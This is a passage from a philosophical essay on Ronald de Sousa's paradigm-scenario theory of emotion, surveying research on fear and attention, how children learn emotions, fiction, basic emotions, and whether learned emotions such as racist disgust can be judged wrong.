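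De Sousa's defenders can reply that evoking a scenario takes much less discrimination than acting well in one. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux described two routes by which the brain produces fear. The fast one runs from the thalamus, a relay station for the senses, straight to the amygdala, a structure involved in fear. The slower one passes through the cortex, which analyses the stimulus in more detail. A crude match on the fast route could therefore start the fear, which would then direct a more careful look. This is plausible for a dark shape on the path, but a missing name has no characteristic shape for the fast route to match. The philosopher Karen Jones makes the same point about jealousy. The smell of perfume, or a partner being late again, triggers jealousy only when a person sees it *as* evidence of infidelity.

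Learning may fill the gap. Majeed, in *Does Modularity Undermine the Pro-Emotion Consensus?*, distinguishes what a system can draw on while it is working from what it can absorb over a lifetime. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, a person's vocabulary grows for years, but she interprets a sentence with the words she already has, without stopping to learn new ones. Emotions could work the same way. Priya has been left out of thanks, invitations and team photographs before, and each time she or someone else treated it as significant. By the day of the meeting she is already sensitive to such omissions and doesn't have to work out that they matter.

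This answer moves the difficulty to childhood, where inborn interests and correction by adults make it easier to deal with. Majeed accepts that stored sensitivities are not enough when a problem is new to a person in the respects that matter. The person then needs slower processes that consider the details of the case.

We still need to explain how a situation evokes the right scenario out of all those a person has stored. If Priya had to compare the meeting with each of them, she would face the frame problem again. In 1987 de Sousa guessed that connectionist systems, networks of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells, would model emotion better than conventional digital programs. He later remarked in the encyclopedia entry that the suggestion "hasn't gone anywhere", but it is useful here because some networks that have stored several patterns can recover a whole one from a fragment,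 without checking the patterns one at a time. Something similar might let a late arrival and a phone evoke jealousy without a search.

However, which situations such a network treats as similar depends on how it encodes them, and any two situations are alike in countless ways. Priya's meeting is like a funeral in its seating and like a bus journey in its length. The armchair and the face-down phone share a pattern of affection between people, which nobody can see. When he spoke to Price, de Sousa left open how the brain registers this kind of similarity. Without an answer to that question, the replies show that evocation need not be circular but don't explain how it works.

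I think the objection leaves de Sousa with the more modest claim that perception, habit and past learning bring a person to a roughly suitable interpretation, and the emotion then keeps her from considering everything else. The interpretation and the emotion can also strengthen each other. A hint from Iago makes Cassio's hasty exit stand out, which makes Othello slightly jealous, and his jealousy makes the next hint stand out more. This loop can start from very little, so it isn't viciously circular, but it can lead a person far from the facts.

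### Emotions and modules

Another way to explain how emotions limit what people consider is to treat them as *modules*, fast mental systems that cannot use most of what a person knows. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the classic account of modules in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He called this restriction *information encapsulation* and thought that vision has it, which would explain why optical illusions persist even when people know they are illusions. In Fodor's view, an encapsulated system avoids the frame problem because it has so little information to search. General reasoning does face the problem because it can draw on everything a person knows.

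De Sousa proposes that emotions make up for this weakness of reasoning by imitating the closure of perception. He told Dąbrowski that they only "mimic" modules. Vision remains closed permanently, but once someone's anger has subsided, she can see other points of view if she is willing to. De Sousa also has an ethical reason for resisting the view that emotions actually are modules. According to Majeed's *Modularity and the Politics of Emotion Categorisation* (2022), he thinks that reducing emotions to a limited number of modules conflicts with the hope of a richer emotional life.

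In his paper on encapsulation, Majeed concludes that closure contributes nothing to salience itself. Emotions feel good or bad, and so they represent their objects as good or bad. People are drawn to information they represent as good or bad and neglect the rest, whether or not the process that produced the emotion had access to their beliefs. Closure keeps a system from using background knowledge, but it doesn't limit what comes in from the world, so it doesn't make one sound in the street stand out from another.

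Majeed allows that closure makes emotional responses more efficient, though often not by much. Speed matters when a car is coming at you, but it matters less for the robot in a well-known story by Daniel Dennett, which wastes time considering everything it knows while a bomb ticks beside it. The robot probably needs some of that knowledge to escape, such as where the exits are. Closure also saves little mental effort, since beliefs can influence an emotion without deliberation.

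The greater benefit, according to Majeed, is protection. He imagines a woman who believes that a good life consists in appreciating beauty wherever she can. She is walking alone down a dark alley where a streetlamp shines on the wet pavement, and she hears an unfamiliar noise. If her beliefs could adjust her fear, she might go on admiring the reflection. Because they can't, the noise takes priority. For the same reason, she can be left with a fear or jealousy that she would be better off without.

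Majeed argues convincingly that salience doesn't require closure, but the distinction between good and bad feelings is too coarse to explain everything that emotions do to attention. It may explain why something stands out, but not what does. Fear and anger both feel bad, yet a frightened person looks for the exit and an angry one for the culprit. Nor does feeling bad explain why Othello asks about whispering and not about money. The scenario explains these differences. Majeed leaves room for this, since he says that biology and culture give emotions their particular biases and mentions paradigm scenarios as one way people acquire them.

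### Evidence that fear directs attention

De Sousa offered the claim about salience as a "very general biological hypothesis", without experiments of his own. In *Fear and the Focus of Attention* (2002), the philosophers Luc Faucher and Christine Tappolet compared it with psychological research. According to Majeed, they argue that the evidence supports it, at least for fear and anxiety.

One common experiment is the dot-probe task. Two words or faces, one threatening and one neutral, appear briefly on a screen, and then a dot replaces one of them. If people respond faster when the dot appears where the threat was, they were probably already attending to that spot. In another task, people name the colour a word is printed in. If they are slower with "cancer" than with "carpet", the word's meaning has presumably drawn their attention away from the colour.

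In 2007, Yair Bar-Haim and colleagues pooled 172 studies of this kind in *Threat-Related Attentional Bias in Anxious and Nonanxious Individuals*, covering 2,263 anxious people and 1,768 who were not anxious. Anxious people showed a bias towards threat of d = 0.45, a little under half a standard deviation, while people who were not anxious showed no such bias. The bias was about as large in children as in adults, and in people with a diagnosed disorder as in people who were very anxious but had no diagnosis. It also appeared when the threatening items were shown too briefly for people to be aware of them.

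The difference between the groups fits de Sousa's account, because everyone saw the same threatening words and only the anxious participants were drawn to them. But most of those participants were anxious by temperament or had a disorder, so the results are better evidence about lasting tendencies than about what happens when a particular situation evokes fear.

Later work suggests that the figure of 0.45 may be too high, at least for the dot-probe task. Anne-Wil Kruijt, Sam Parsons and Elaine Fox (2019) collected measurements taken before treatment in thirteen clinical trials for anxiety. Across 1,005 patients, the average bias towards threat was 1.8 milliseconds, which is not significantly different from zero. Researchers had no reason to leave a trial unpublished because its patients showed no bias at the start, so selective publication may have distorted these data less than those in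 the older studies. However, the data come from a single task and include no comparison group.

Pleasant things can attract attention, as threats do. Eva Pool and colleagues (2016) combined 243 studies of more than 9,000 healthy people and found a modest bias towards positive images and words over neutral ones, with an effect size of about 0.26. The bias was larger when the items related to something the person cared about at the time, such as food for someone hungry. *Processing emotional facial expressions* (2002) includes an experiment with a patient who, because of brain damage, missed one of two things shown at the same time. The patient tended to miss fearful and happy faces less often than neutral ones. This is a tendency in a single person, but it fits the larger result from Pool and colleagues.

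These experiments measure which item on a screen a person attends to, but de Sousa's claim also covers the questions people ask, the inferences they draw and the options they consider. In his paper on the pro-emotion consensus, Majeed notes the same limitation in the evidence that Faucher and Tappolet discuss. That evidence concerns attention to things in the environment, and its connection with choosing between possible responses needs further investigation.

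There is also some evidence that emotion affects inference. Michael Eysenck and colleagues (1991) gave people ambiguous sentences, such as one about a doctor examining a child's "growth", which could mean her height or a tumour. A later memory test showed that anxious patients had interpreted more of the sentences as threatening than people without anxiety had. Patients who had recovered from anxiety did not show this bias. Eysenck and colleagues concluded that the bias reflected the patients' current mood, which fits de Sousa's view that an emotion's influence on thinking weakens when the emotion subsides. However, the study compared different groups, so it can't show directly that anyone's interpretations changed as their anxiety passed.

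## How people learn emotional situations from experience, observation, instruction and stories

The anxious patients in those experiments already had their habits of attention before the experiments began. De Sousa claims that children first acquire such habits in daily life and that stories later reinforce them, and psychologists can test parts of this claim. Nora learned about jealousy in four ways: her mother responded to her, she watched her father go quiet, he told her she was jealous, and she heard the story of Joseph. Researchers have mostly studied these ways of learning one at a time, and mostly for fear, so their findings may not apply to jealousy or shame. Experimenters can produce mild fear in minutes and measure it through skin responses, but they could not ethically make two-year-olds jealous by giving them a rival.

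### Smiles, masks and blank faces

*Smiling* (Messinger, 2008), a review of research on young children, reports that newborns smile about once every five minutes during dreaming sleep. They begin to smile at a parent's face four to six weeks after birth, or after the due date if they were premature. The start therefore seems to depend more on how mature the nervous system is than on how long the baby has been looking at faces.

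A mother usually answers her infant's smile within about two seconds, often with a stronger smile, and parents rarely stop smiling before the infant does. The infant then either smiles more or looks away, apparently to calm down. When researchers ask the parent to hold a still, unresponsive face, the infant's smiling drops sharply, and it recovers almost fully when play resumes. Between two and six months, infants increasingly save their biggest smiles, with open mouths and raised cheeks, for when they are looking at a smiling mother. A response they had from birth has become tied to a type of situation, roughly as the theory of paradigm scenarios predicts.

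Simple reward does not explain this well. When an examiner rewards every smile by smiling, talking and tickling, infants smile more at first but soon tire of it. Messinger also reports that two-month-olds smile less at a stranger who responds to them less or more than their mother does. Apparently they have already learned what a normal exchange is like in their family.

Observations of this kind can't separate teaching from growing up, since the infants might have changed in the same way with less responsive parents. Comparing cultures helps to separate the two. Viktoriya Wörmann and colleagues (2012) filmed 20 mothers and infants in the German city of Münster, where parents spend a lot of time face to face with their babies, and 24 in rural Nso families in Cameroon, where parents spend much less. At six weeks, the two groups smiled at each other equally little. At twelve weeks, the German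 mothers and infants smiled at and imitated each other more than the Nso pairs did. The timing suggests that all infants start out able to smile and that their families then influence how often they smile and at whom. However, the groups differed in many other ways, and the study measured smiling, not joy.

The setting also affects how infants interpret an odd event. Alan Sroufe, Everett Waters and Leah Matas (1974) studied how ten-month-olds reacted when an adult put on a mask. When the mother wore the mask at home, infants tended to smile and laugh. They were more likely to stare or become distressed when a stranger wore the same mask, or when they were in an unfamiliar laboratory. The infants were therefore responding to the whole situation, including who was there and whether they felt safe.

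Gina Mireault and colleagues (2015) followed 37 infants from five to seven months old and asked their parents to behave absurdly towards them, sometimes laughing and sometimes keeping a blank face. The infants smiled at the absurdity in both conditions, so they did not need a parent's cue to find it funny. But at five and six months, they smiled for longer if the parent laughed. At seven months, infants who had been looking at the event were more likely to smile at it only if the parent was amused, and they looked away more often if the parent's face was blank. Nora's father did something similar when he classified the pinch.

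### Watching someone else

By the second half of their first year, infants look at adults when they are unsure about something, which psychologists call *social referencing*. The best-known demonstration, described in *Maternal Emotional Signaling* (Sorce, 1985), uses a visual cliff, a table with strong glass covering an apparent drop. One-year-olds crawled up to a drop that looked 30 centimetres deep while their mothers, on the far side, held a single expression. Of 19 infants whose mothers looked happy, 14 crossed. None of the 17 whose mothers looked afraid did. Angry faces also stopped nearly all the infants, but a third of those who saw a sad face crossed, so the infants were responding to more than whether a face was pleasant or unpleasant.

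*Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) describes serious faults in the experiment. About 40 per cent of the infants dropped out. Each remaining infant had a single trial, in which the mother held a frozen expression that may itself upset babies. A drop of 30 centimetres is plainly risky for most crawlers of that age, so it was a poor test of what they do when they are unsure. In the fear condition, 11 of the 17 infants went over the edge, felt the glass and then retreated. Without the glass they would have fallen, so it is wrong to describe them as heeding their mothers' warning.

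Karasik and her colleagues built a drop without glass that they could set from 0 to 90 centimetres, with an experimenter ready to catch the infant. They tested 30 infants: 11 experienced crawlers and 10 new walkers aged twelve months, and 9 experienced walkers aged eighteen months. The mothers could talk and gesture freely, encouraging their infants on some trials and discouraging them on others. Experienced infants followed their mothers' advice when they could not tell by looking whether the drop was safe. New walkers followed it inconsistently, and only at the most extreme drops. In earlier work with an adjustable slope, new walkers went over the edge of an impossibly steep 50-degree slope on more than half of the trials in which their mothers urged them to stop. A parent's face is therefore one source of information among several, and it matters most to children with enough experience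 to be unsure whether something is safe.

Researchers also disagree about why infants look up. *Determining the Function of Social Referencing* describes the standard view, that they want information, and a rival view that Dare Baldwin and Louis Moses proposed in 1996, that they may only want comfort. On the rival view, a mother's frightened face stops the infant by upsetting it, without teaching it anything about the drop. One of Sorce's conditions counts against this, because when there was no drop, the few infants who looked up and saw a frightened face hesitated but crossed anyway.

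None of this shows that a fear outlasts the moment, as it must to become part of an emotional repertoire. To test for a lasting effect, Friederike Gerull and Ronald Rapee (2002) showed 30 toddlers a rubber snake and a rubber spider while their mothers looked either pleased or frightened and disgusted. The toys came back one minute and ten minutes later, when the mothers' faces were neutral, and the toddlers still avoided whichever toy had upset their mother. Ten minutes is not long, but the toddlers were now responding to the toy itself rather than to their mother's expression. Infants can also learn a social fear by watching their mothers. In a study reviewed in *Exposure to Parents' Negative Emotions as a Developmental Pathway*, Marc de Rosnay and colleagues trained mothers without anxiety disorders to act nervously with a stranger while their infants, aged 12 to 14 months, looked on. The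 infants were then warier of the stranger.

Monkey studies provide the best evidence of longer-lasting effects and allow better control over what the learner has seen before. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested whether a monkey can learn to fear anything that it sees another monkey fear. They filmed two monkeys reacting in terror to a live snake and a very large toy one, then edited the film so that the monkeys appeared to be reacting to a smaller toy snake or, in another version, to artificial flowers. The 22 observers had grown up in a laboratory, so folklore about snakes could not affect the result, as it might with human adults.

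Each observer watched only one version, over twelve sessions in three or four weeks. Before and after, the researchers put food behind an open box holding a toy snake, some flowers or a wooden block, and timed how long the monkey took to reach over it. They also counted signs of disturbance, such as clutching the cage or grimacing. At first both groups reached quickly. Afterwards, the monkeys that had watched the snake film were much slower to reach over the snake than over the block, and much more disturbed. The monkeys that had watched the flower film treated the flowers just as they treated the block. In a second experiment, with 20 other monkeys, a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit replaced the snake and the flowers, and the monkeys learned to fear only the crocodile.

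The monkeys' difficulty in learning about flowers was specific to fear. In an earlier experiment, Cook and Mineka had used the same filmed flowers as a signal for food, and monkeys learned about them nearly as fast as about snakes. Seeing calm behavior first can also protect a monkey from learning fear. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* reports a related experiment by Mineka and Cook in which monkeys that first watched another monkey behave calmly around snakes learned less fear, or none, when they later saw a frightened monkey.

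Human toddlers appear to be less selective than the monkeys. Kathrin Dubi and colleagues (2008) repeated Gerull and Rapee's procedure with 71 toddlers, adding flowers and mushrooms to the rubber snakes and spiders. A mother's negative expression made the toddlers avoid the flowers and mushrooms about as much as the snakes and spiders.

### Being told

A child can learn that traffic is dangerous from a parent's warning, without being hit by a car or seeing the parent act afraid. Andy Field and Joanne Lawson (2003) tested the effect of such warnings by telling 59 children, aged six to nine, about Australian marsupials they had never heard of. Each child heard a frightening description of one animal, a pleasant description of another and nothing about a third. The children came to believe that the first animal was dangerous. A reaction-time task, in which they sorted words and pictures too quickly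 for much deliberation, showed the same association. When asked to put a hand into boxes that supposedly held the animals, they hesitated longest over the one described as frightening, though they had never encountered it or seen anyone afraid of it.

Field and Schorah (2007) later found that children's hearts beat faster when they approached the box with the animal they had been told was dangerous. In another study, the changed beliefs were still detectable after up to six months. Warnings therefore affect what children do and how their bodies react, as well as what they believe.

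Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps (2004) compared how adults learn fear from experience, observation and instruction. One group saw a face and received mild shocks with it. A second group watched a film of someone else receiving the shocks and wincing. A third group only heard that they would get between one and three shocks with that face. The researchers then measured the sweat response in participants' skin. On some trials, everyone could see the face clearly. On others, it appeared very briefly before another image replaced it, so people were not aware of having seen it. This technique is called *masking*.

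| How people learned that the face meant a shock | Skin response to a face they could see | Skin response to a masked face |
|---|---|---|
| They received the shocks | Yes | Yes |
| They watched someone else receive them | Yes, about as strong | Yes |
| The experimenter told them | Yes, about as strong | No |

The three routes differed only on the masked trials, where instruction did not produce a fear response to faces that people did not recognise. In de Sousa's terms, the instructed group feared the right target once they knew it was there, but their fear did not help them notice it. This matters for a theory in which the main role of emotions is to control what stands out before anyone has thought about it.

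The finding is less secure than it looks in the table. According to *Early Responses to Nonconscious Fear‐Conditioned Faces*, experiments on fear of masked images have given inconsistent results, and critics say that some did not check carefully enough whether people had consciously seen the images. This criticism weakens the claim that the response was unconscious. It affects the comparison between groups less, because all three saw the faces equally briefly and only the group that had relied on words failed to respond.

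More recent work also shows a smaller gap between learning from descriptions and learning by watching. *Learning via instructions about observations* compares people who watched a man react to an unpleasant sound in his headphones with people who read about his reactions. The sound followed four of the six appearances of one coloured square and never followed another square. By about the third appearance of the first square, the man looked anxious as soon as it came up. The reading group saw some examples of his reactions and then read which square went with them. Across four experiments of this general kind, descriptions reliably changed how people responded, but results were mixed on whether they worked as well as watching.

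Verbal reassurance was less effective when it conflicted with what children saw. In *Inhibition of Vicariously Learned Fear in Children Using Positive Modeling*, one group of children read reassuring information about unfamiliar animals before seeing those animals alongside pictures of frightened faces. The information did not reduce the fear they learned. In a second experiment, some children first saw the animals with happy faces, and others saw the animals alone several times. Both treatments reduced the fear that the children learned afterwards. The paper's proposed explanation is that protection works best when children learn it in the same way as the threat. So telling a child that spiders are harmless is unlikely to help much if the child sees the parent flinch at them.

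### Stories

A warning about one animal is only part of a story. A full story includes what happened, how somebody felt and what they did about it, which are also the parts of a paradigm scenario. The psychologists Sherri Widen and James Russell think that children's knowledge of each emotion takes a similar form, which they call a *script*. A script is an ordered set of causes, feelings, expressions and consequences. On this view, a child who understands fear knows that something threatening comes before it and running away comes after.

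Children learn these scripts gradually. Widen and Russell asked preschoolers to name the emotion in photographs of faces. The youngest mostly distinguished feeling good from feeling bad, and used one word for several of the bad feelings that adults distinguish. Children used "happy" first, then "sad" and "angry", and later "scared", "surprised" and "disgusted". *Children's Scripts for Social Emotions* (2010) compared faces with brief stories that gave the cause of an emotion and what the person did as a result. For emotions such as embarrassment and shame, children named the emotion more accurately from a story than from a face. Some of the earlier work found the same for fear, which would be surprising if everyone could read a frightened face from birth.

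This supports de Sousa on one point, that children organise what they know about an emotion around situations and responses. The early division into good and bad also fits the suggestion that Nora began with something vaguer than jealousy. However, the tests measure whether children can name emotions, and a child could feel embarrassed for years before she could say which of two people in a story was embarrassed. The results also don't show that she learned the script from stories.

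Jeanne Tsai and colleagues (2007) varied what children heard in the last of three studies in *Learning What Feelings to Desire*. The first two had found that European American preschoolers liked excited smiles and activities more than Taiwanese preschoolers did, and that best-selling American storybooks showed more excitement than Taiwanese ones. Either difference might have caused the other, or something else in the two cultures might have caused both. In the third study, the researchers therefore read some children an exciting storybook and others a calm one. In both countries, the exciting book shifted children's preferences towards exciting activities and changed which kind of smile they thought was happier.

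So a story can change which feelings a child finds attractive and what she thinks happiness looks like. This experimental result supports the theory, but it has limits. The researchers measured the change just after the reading. The children already knew how excitement and calm feel, so the book didn't have to introduce either feeling. Storybooks for preschoolers also have pictures, so the children were watching as well as listening.

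Researchers have tested whether reading fiction makes adults better at understanding others. In 2013, David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that reading a few pages of literary fiction improved people's scores on a test of judging emotions from photographs of eyes. Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues (2016) tried to repeat this with 792 people and found no benefit. David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir (2018) then combined 14 experiments that compared reading fiction with reading non-fiction or nothing, and found that fiction raised scores by about 0.15 of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen fiction reader would outscore a randomly chosen member of a comparison group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if fiction made no difference.

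The effect is small, but so was the amount of reading, often a single short text. We can learn almost nothing from these experiments about the effects of years of reading. Simply comparing long-time readers with other people wouldn't show those effects either, because the two groups differ in too many other ways. The experiments also measure how well readers recognise emotions in others. Nora discovered in Proust that jealousy could be a desire for information, and a test with photographs of eyes would not detect that kind of learning.

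### Feeling for people who do not exist

Stories can teach emotions, rather than just facts about them, only if readers feel something, and it's not obvious how they can. The philosophers Colin Radford and Michael Weston raised this problem in 1975 in "How Can We Be Moved by the Fate of Anna Karenina?" Three claims each sound right but can't all be true: readers are moved by what happens to Anna, people can be moved by someone's fate only if they believe that person exists, and readers know that Anna doesn't exist. Philosophers call this the *paradox of fiction*.

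Radford in effect kept all three claims by concluding that readers' emotions are irrational. Kendall Walton (1978) rejected the first claim. In his example, Charles watches a film in which green slime oozes towards the camera. His heart pounds and he grips his seat, but he doesn't run out of the cinema or call the police. Walton concluded that Charles is playing a game of make-believe in which his pounding heart counts as fear, and that he isn't literally afraid.

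Most philosophers now reject the second claim instead. Fear of flying suggests that people can feel an emotion without the corresponding belief, and people can also be moved by the thought of events that may never happen, such as the death of a healthy child. Walton's point about Charles's failure to run still needs an answer, but nonfiction can also produce emotion without action, since someone reading a history of the Lisbon earthquake may be horrified and stay in her chair.

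Peter Goldie builds on this in "Narrative, Emotion, and Perspective" (2003). He treats emotions about fictional people as genuine and similar to the emotions people have about real events they know only through a narrative. The reader sees the events from outside, knows things the characters don't, and feels what is appropriate to her own position, which is often different from what the characters feel. Nora feels some pity and embarrassment for Swann as she reads about his jealousy under the lighted window, and she is amused when he knocks at the wrong house.

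This deals with the paradox but raises a difficulty for de Sousa. If Nora feels pity while Swann feels jealousy, she rehearses pity and learns something closer to a description of jealousy. She can make that description part of her own scenario by imagining herself under the window, or by remembering the passage the next time her husband is late, but either way she has to draw on jealousy she already has. A story in which the reader's situation resembles the character's, such as a ghost story told in the dark, can teach a response more directly.

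An experiment by Marco Sperduti and colleagues (2016) gives this some support. They showed people short film clips, describing some as real and others as fiction. For unpleasant clips, people reported weaker feelings when they thought they were watching fiction, but they sweated just as much. Clips that reminded people of events in their own lives produced stronger feelings, which offset the effect of the fictional label. Fiction therefore seems to produce ordinary emotions that are somewhat weaker, and the viewer's own past affects how much weaker.

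### Are the basic emotions innate?

The evidence so far fits the idea that people learn what to feel and when. Another tradition holds that the most important emotions require little learning. The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that anger, fear, disgust, sadness, happiness and surprise are *basic emotions*. He thought evolution has given everyone an automatic program for each, which sets off coordinated changes in the face, the body and readiness to act.

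Ekman's best-known evidence comes from the Fore, a people of Papua New Guinea. He and Wallace Friesen (1971) tested 189 adults and 130 children who had had little contact with outsiders. The participants heard a one-line story, such as one about a man whose child had died, and picked the matching face from a few photographs of Westerners. Most picked the face that Ekman and Friesen expected, although adults often could not tell fear from surprise. Having only a few photographs to choose from makes agreement easier. Carlos Crivelli and colleagues (2016) also found that adolescents in the Trobriand Islands commonly saw the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fearful as a threat. David Matsumoto and Bob Willingham (2009) compared the faces of sighted judo athletes with those of athletes blind from birth, just after they had won or lost a medal match. The faces were much the same, and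 the blind athletes can't have learned theirs by watching.

Paul Griffiths used this research to object to general theories of emotion. In *What Emotions Really Are* (1997), he accepts that automatic programs of the kind Ekman described exist, but argues that they have little in common with emotions such as guilt or envy, which can last for weeks and depend on complicated thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who deny that the everyday category of emotion is a natural kind, a grouping about which science can make useful generalisations. If he is right, de Sousa's single account of how people learn emotions covers things that have no common explanation. For the automatic programs, a child would learn at most what triggers them.

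De Sousa's reply rests on the evolved biases he mentioned in his interview with Price. These biases make some associations easier to learn, but the individual still has to learn them. Cook and Mineka's laboratory monkeys fit this description. They weren't slow to reach over the toy snake before they saw any film, so their fear of snakes was not complete at birth. The snake film then worked better than the flower film, so their learning did not start from nothing. Evolved biases might also explain why, as Cook and Mineka mention, phobias of snakes, spiders and heights are common but phobias of electrical sockets and guns are rare, though sockets and guns probably hurt people at least as often.

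Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, go further than de Sousa would. They propose a fear module, centred on the amygdala, that responds most readily to threats our ancestors faced and that reasoning hardly affects. The evidence for such strong biases in humans is mixed, as *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* notes. In *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli*, 30 participants learned to associate pictures of snakes with an unpleasant event no more readily than pictures of wallabies, even when they were not aware of seeing the pictures. The toddlers who learned to avoid mushrooms are also evidence against a strong bias.

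Other evidence suggests that fear of snakes is partly inborn. *Are Humans Prepared to Detect, Fear, and Avoid Snakes?* cites month-old capuchin monkeys that gave alarm calls at live snakes. It concludes that primates probably have both inborn and acquired ways of coming to fear snakes, and warns that simplified laboratory pictures may hide how they respond to real snakes in natural settings.

De Sousa's reply succeeds against the claim that basic emotions need no learning, but it concedes that biology supplies most of the fear response and a preference among targets, with experience filling in the rest. Griffiths could readily accept that. His other point, that guilt and envy work differently, supports de Sousa, because scenarios have the largest role in those emotions. Nobody has identified a facial expression or bodily program peculiar to jealousy, and what counts as intruding on a relationship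 varies from one society to another. But hardly any of the experiments on learning concern such emotions.

### How much words can do alone

An adult who is told that a face will bring a shock sweats when the face appears, and a child who is told that the cuscus is dangerous keeps her hand out of its box. Both could already feel fear, so they needed little instruction to learn to fear something new, and the effect lasted. Phelps and colleagues (2001) found that people who had been told a coloured square might bring a shock showed activity in the left amygdala when they saw it, though they never received a shock. This suggests that learning from words involves some of the same brain mechanisms as learning from experience.

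A person can also know that a situation is threatening without having the response that normally goes with it. Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1995) studied a woman whose amygdala had been destroyed on both sides of the brain. They showed her coloured slides, one of which always came with a blast from a horn. Afterwards she could say which colour went with the horn, but she never developed a skin response to it. A patient with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory of facts and events, did develop the skin response but couldn't say why. This is thin evidence, with only one patient of each kind, and neither of them learned from words.

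What children are told can change how a later experience affects them. Field and Storksen-Coulson (2007) gave children aged six to eight frightening information about an unfamiliar animal, then a bad experience with either that animal or another. The experience had more effect when the children had already heard something frightening about the animal involved. De Sousa's order, in which life comes first and stories follow, is therefore too simple for any particular fear, since a child may hear about wolves for years before she meets even an aggressive dog. It may still be right about fear in general, because by the time a child can understand a warning, she has already been startled, hurt and comforted many times.

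The experiments can't settle whether verbal learning depends on earlier lived responses, because every participant had such responses and no group of children has learned language without them. The best evidence that it does is indirect. Infants smile, cry and show fear long before they understand a sentence, and in Sperduti's experiment the clips that reminded people of their own lives moved them most.

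Some emotions seem to be learned from talk. The seventeenth-century French writer La Rochefoucauld remarked that some people would never have fallen in love if they had never heard of love. He may have been right about the love letters, the sleeplessness and the conviction that only one person will do, since these vary with what people have read. But the people he described had already missed someone and been glad when that person came back. They learned from books to group feelings they mostly had already, to call the group love, and to expect it.

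## When a learned scenario is wrong and how it can be changed

A child can learn contempt from her mother's face, just as she can learn fear. Suppose Ruth is a white girl growing up in Mississippi in the 1930s. The gardener, who is black, asks for water, and her mother gives him a glass. After he leaves, her mother throws the glass away and washes her hands. Many white families in the segregated South kept separate cups and plates for the black people who worked for them, so Ruth often sees versions of this scene. By the age of six, she would be as disgusted by drinking from the gardener's glass as by eating a slug.

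On de Sousa's account, Ruth has learned part of what disgust is. The situation type includes a glass that a black man has used, and the normal responses are grimacing, throwing the glass in the dustbin and washing with soap. Her disgust is plainly wrong, but it is surprisingly hard to explain in de Sousa's terms why it is wrong.

### Why an emotion always fits its own scenario

The difficulty comes from combining what de Sousa says about scenarios with what he says about fittingness:

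1. People learn an emotion's formal object, the property it ascribes to things, from its paradigm scenarios.
2. An emotion fits when its target has that property.
3. The situation in the scenario sets the standard for having the property, so whatever plays the target's part there has it by definition.
4. An emotion therefore always fits its own scenario, and nobody can show that it doesn't.

De Sousa admits in the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that his theory of paradigm scenarios may put "unreasonable limitations" on how far people can criticise emotions.

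For 130 years, a metal cylinder in a vault near Paris had the same kind of protection. "One kilogram" meant the mass of that cylinder, so no scales could have shown it to be too light. If scenes like the one with the glass taught Ruth what "disgusting" means, telling her that the glass isn't disgusting is like telling someone in those years that the cylinder didn't have a mass of one kilogram.

Some emotions have less of this protection than others. Ruth also learned disgust from sour milk and a dead rat under the porch, both of which foul or sicken whoever touches them. The gardener's glass does neither, so she could use those lessons to reject the one about the glass. Lessons in fear can be checked in a similar way, because anyone can count the injuries. Shame, jealousy and wounded honour are harder to correct, because no illness or injury shows whether something is really shameful, and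 the people who give a child one lesson in shame usually give her the others as well.

### A clown, a cruel joke and a duel

People who call an emotion wrong may have different faults in mind, and the objection does not affect all of them. One fault is a bad match between the scenario and a new situation. When Nora's friend Leo was three, a clown at a party burst a balloon beside his ear. At thirty he meets a clown on the ward where his daughter is recovering from an operation, and his palms sweat. This clown has the same red nose and big shoes, but nothing on the ward is loud or sudden. De Sousa can say that Leo's fear doesn't fit, because he is using the scenario as the standard and saying only that the ward doesn't meet it.

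Other emotions fit their objects but are morally bad to feel. In *The Moralistic Fallacy*, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson (2000) argue that a cruel joke can still be funny even if it is wrong to be amused by it. The fallacy in their title is to conclude that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it. They make the same point about practical reasons. Suppose you have a rich, generous and touchy friend who will stop being generous if he suspects that you envy him. You have an excellent reason not to envy him, but that doesn't make his possessions any less enviable.

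This distinction matters for Ruth, because a critic who says only that her disgust is immoral leaves open the possibility that the gardener really is disgusting and that decent people politely overlook it. Ruth's reaction is recognisable as disgust, as de Sousa says of racist disgust in general, but there is nothing disgusting about the gardener. That would be true even if she hid the feeling all her life and it did no harm.

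Unlike Leo, Ruth hasn't mistaken a new situation for an old one, because the glass was part of the original lesson. Likewise, an officer of the 1820s who challenges a man over an insult at cards may have read the situation exactly as his regiment taught him. Critics of Ruth and the officer have to reject the scenario itself. The objection causes trouble here because they need a standard that the scenario did not supply.

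### Emotional truth

De Sousa replies in part that emotions can be true or false in a fairly literal sense. *Emotional Truth* sets three conditions for calling a mental state true or false. The state must be subject to some standard, it must itself determine which standard that is, and something independent of it must settle whether it meets the standard. A belief meets these conditions because it aims at truth, and whether it is true depends on the world. Fear of a dog meets them because it ascribes danger to the dog, and whether the dog is dangerous doesn't depend on the fear.

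An emotion's success, like a desire's, is separate from its satisfaction. Fear of a house spider is satisfied because the spider exists, but it usually isn't successful because the spider is harmless. Fear of monsters can be successful even though there are no monsters. De Sousa defines emotional truth as success alone, while the philosopher Mikko Salmela thought it more natural to require both success and satisfaction. De Sousa told Price that the dispute was partly about terminology, but he kept his usage because he wanted to measure emotions by their fittingness.

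By this standard Ruth's disgust is false if something other than her scenario determines what is disgusting, and de Sousa accepts that something else does. He writes in *Emotional Truth* that a person's history sets up her paradigm scenarios, but that this defines "only a narrow sense of fit" between a response and a situation. He denies that this fit is the same as value in general or moral rightness. So he can grant that Ruth's disgust fits her scenario and deny that this fit matters much.

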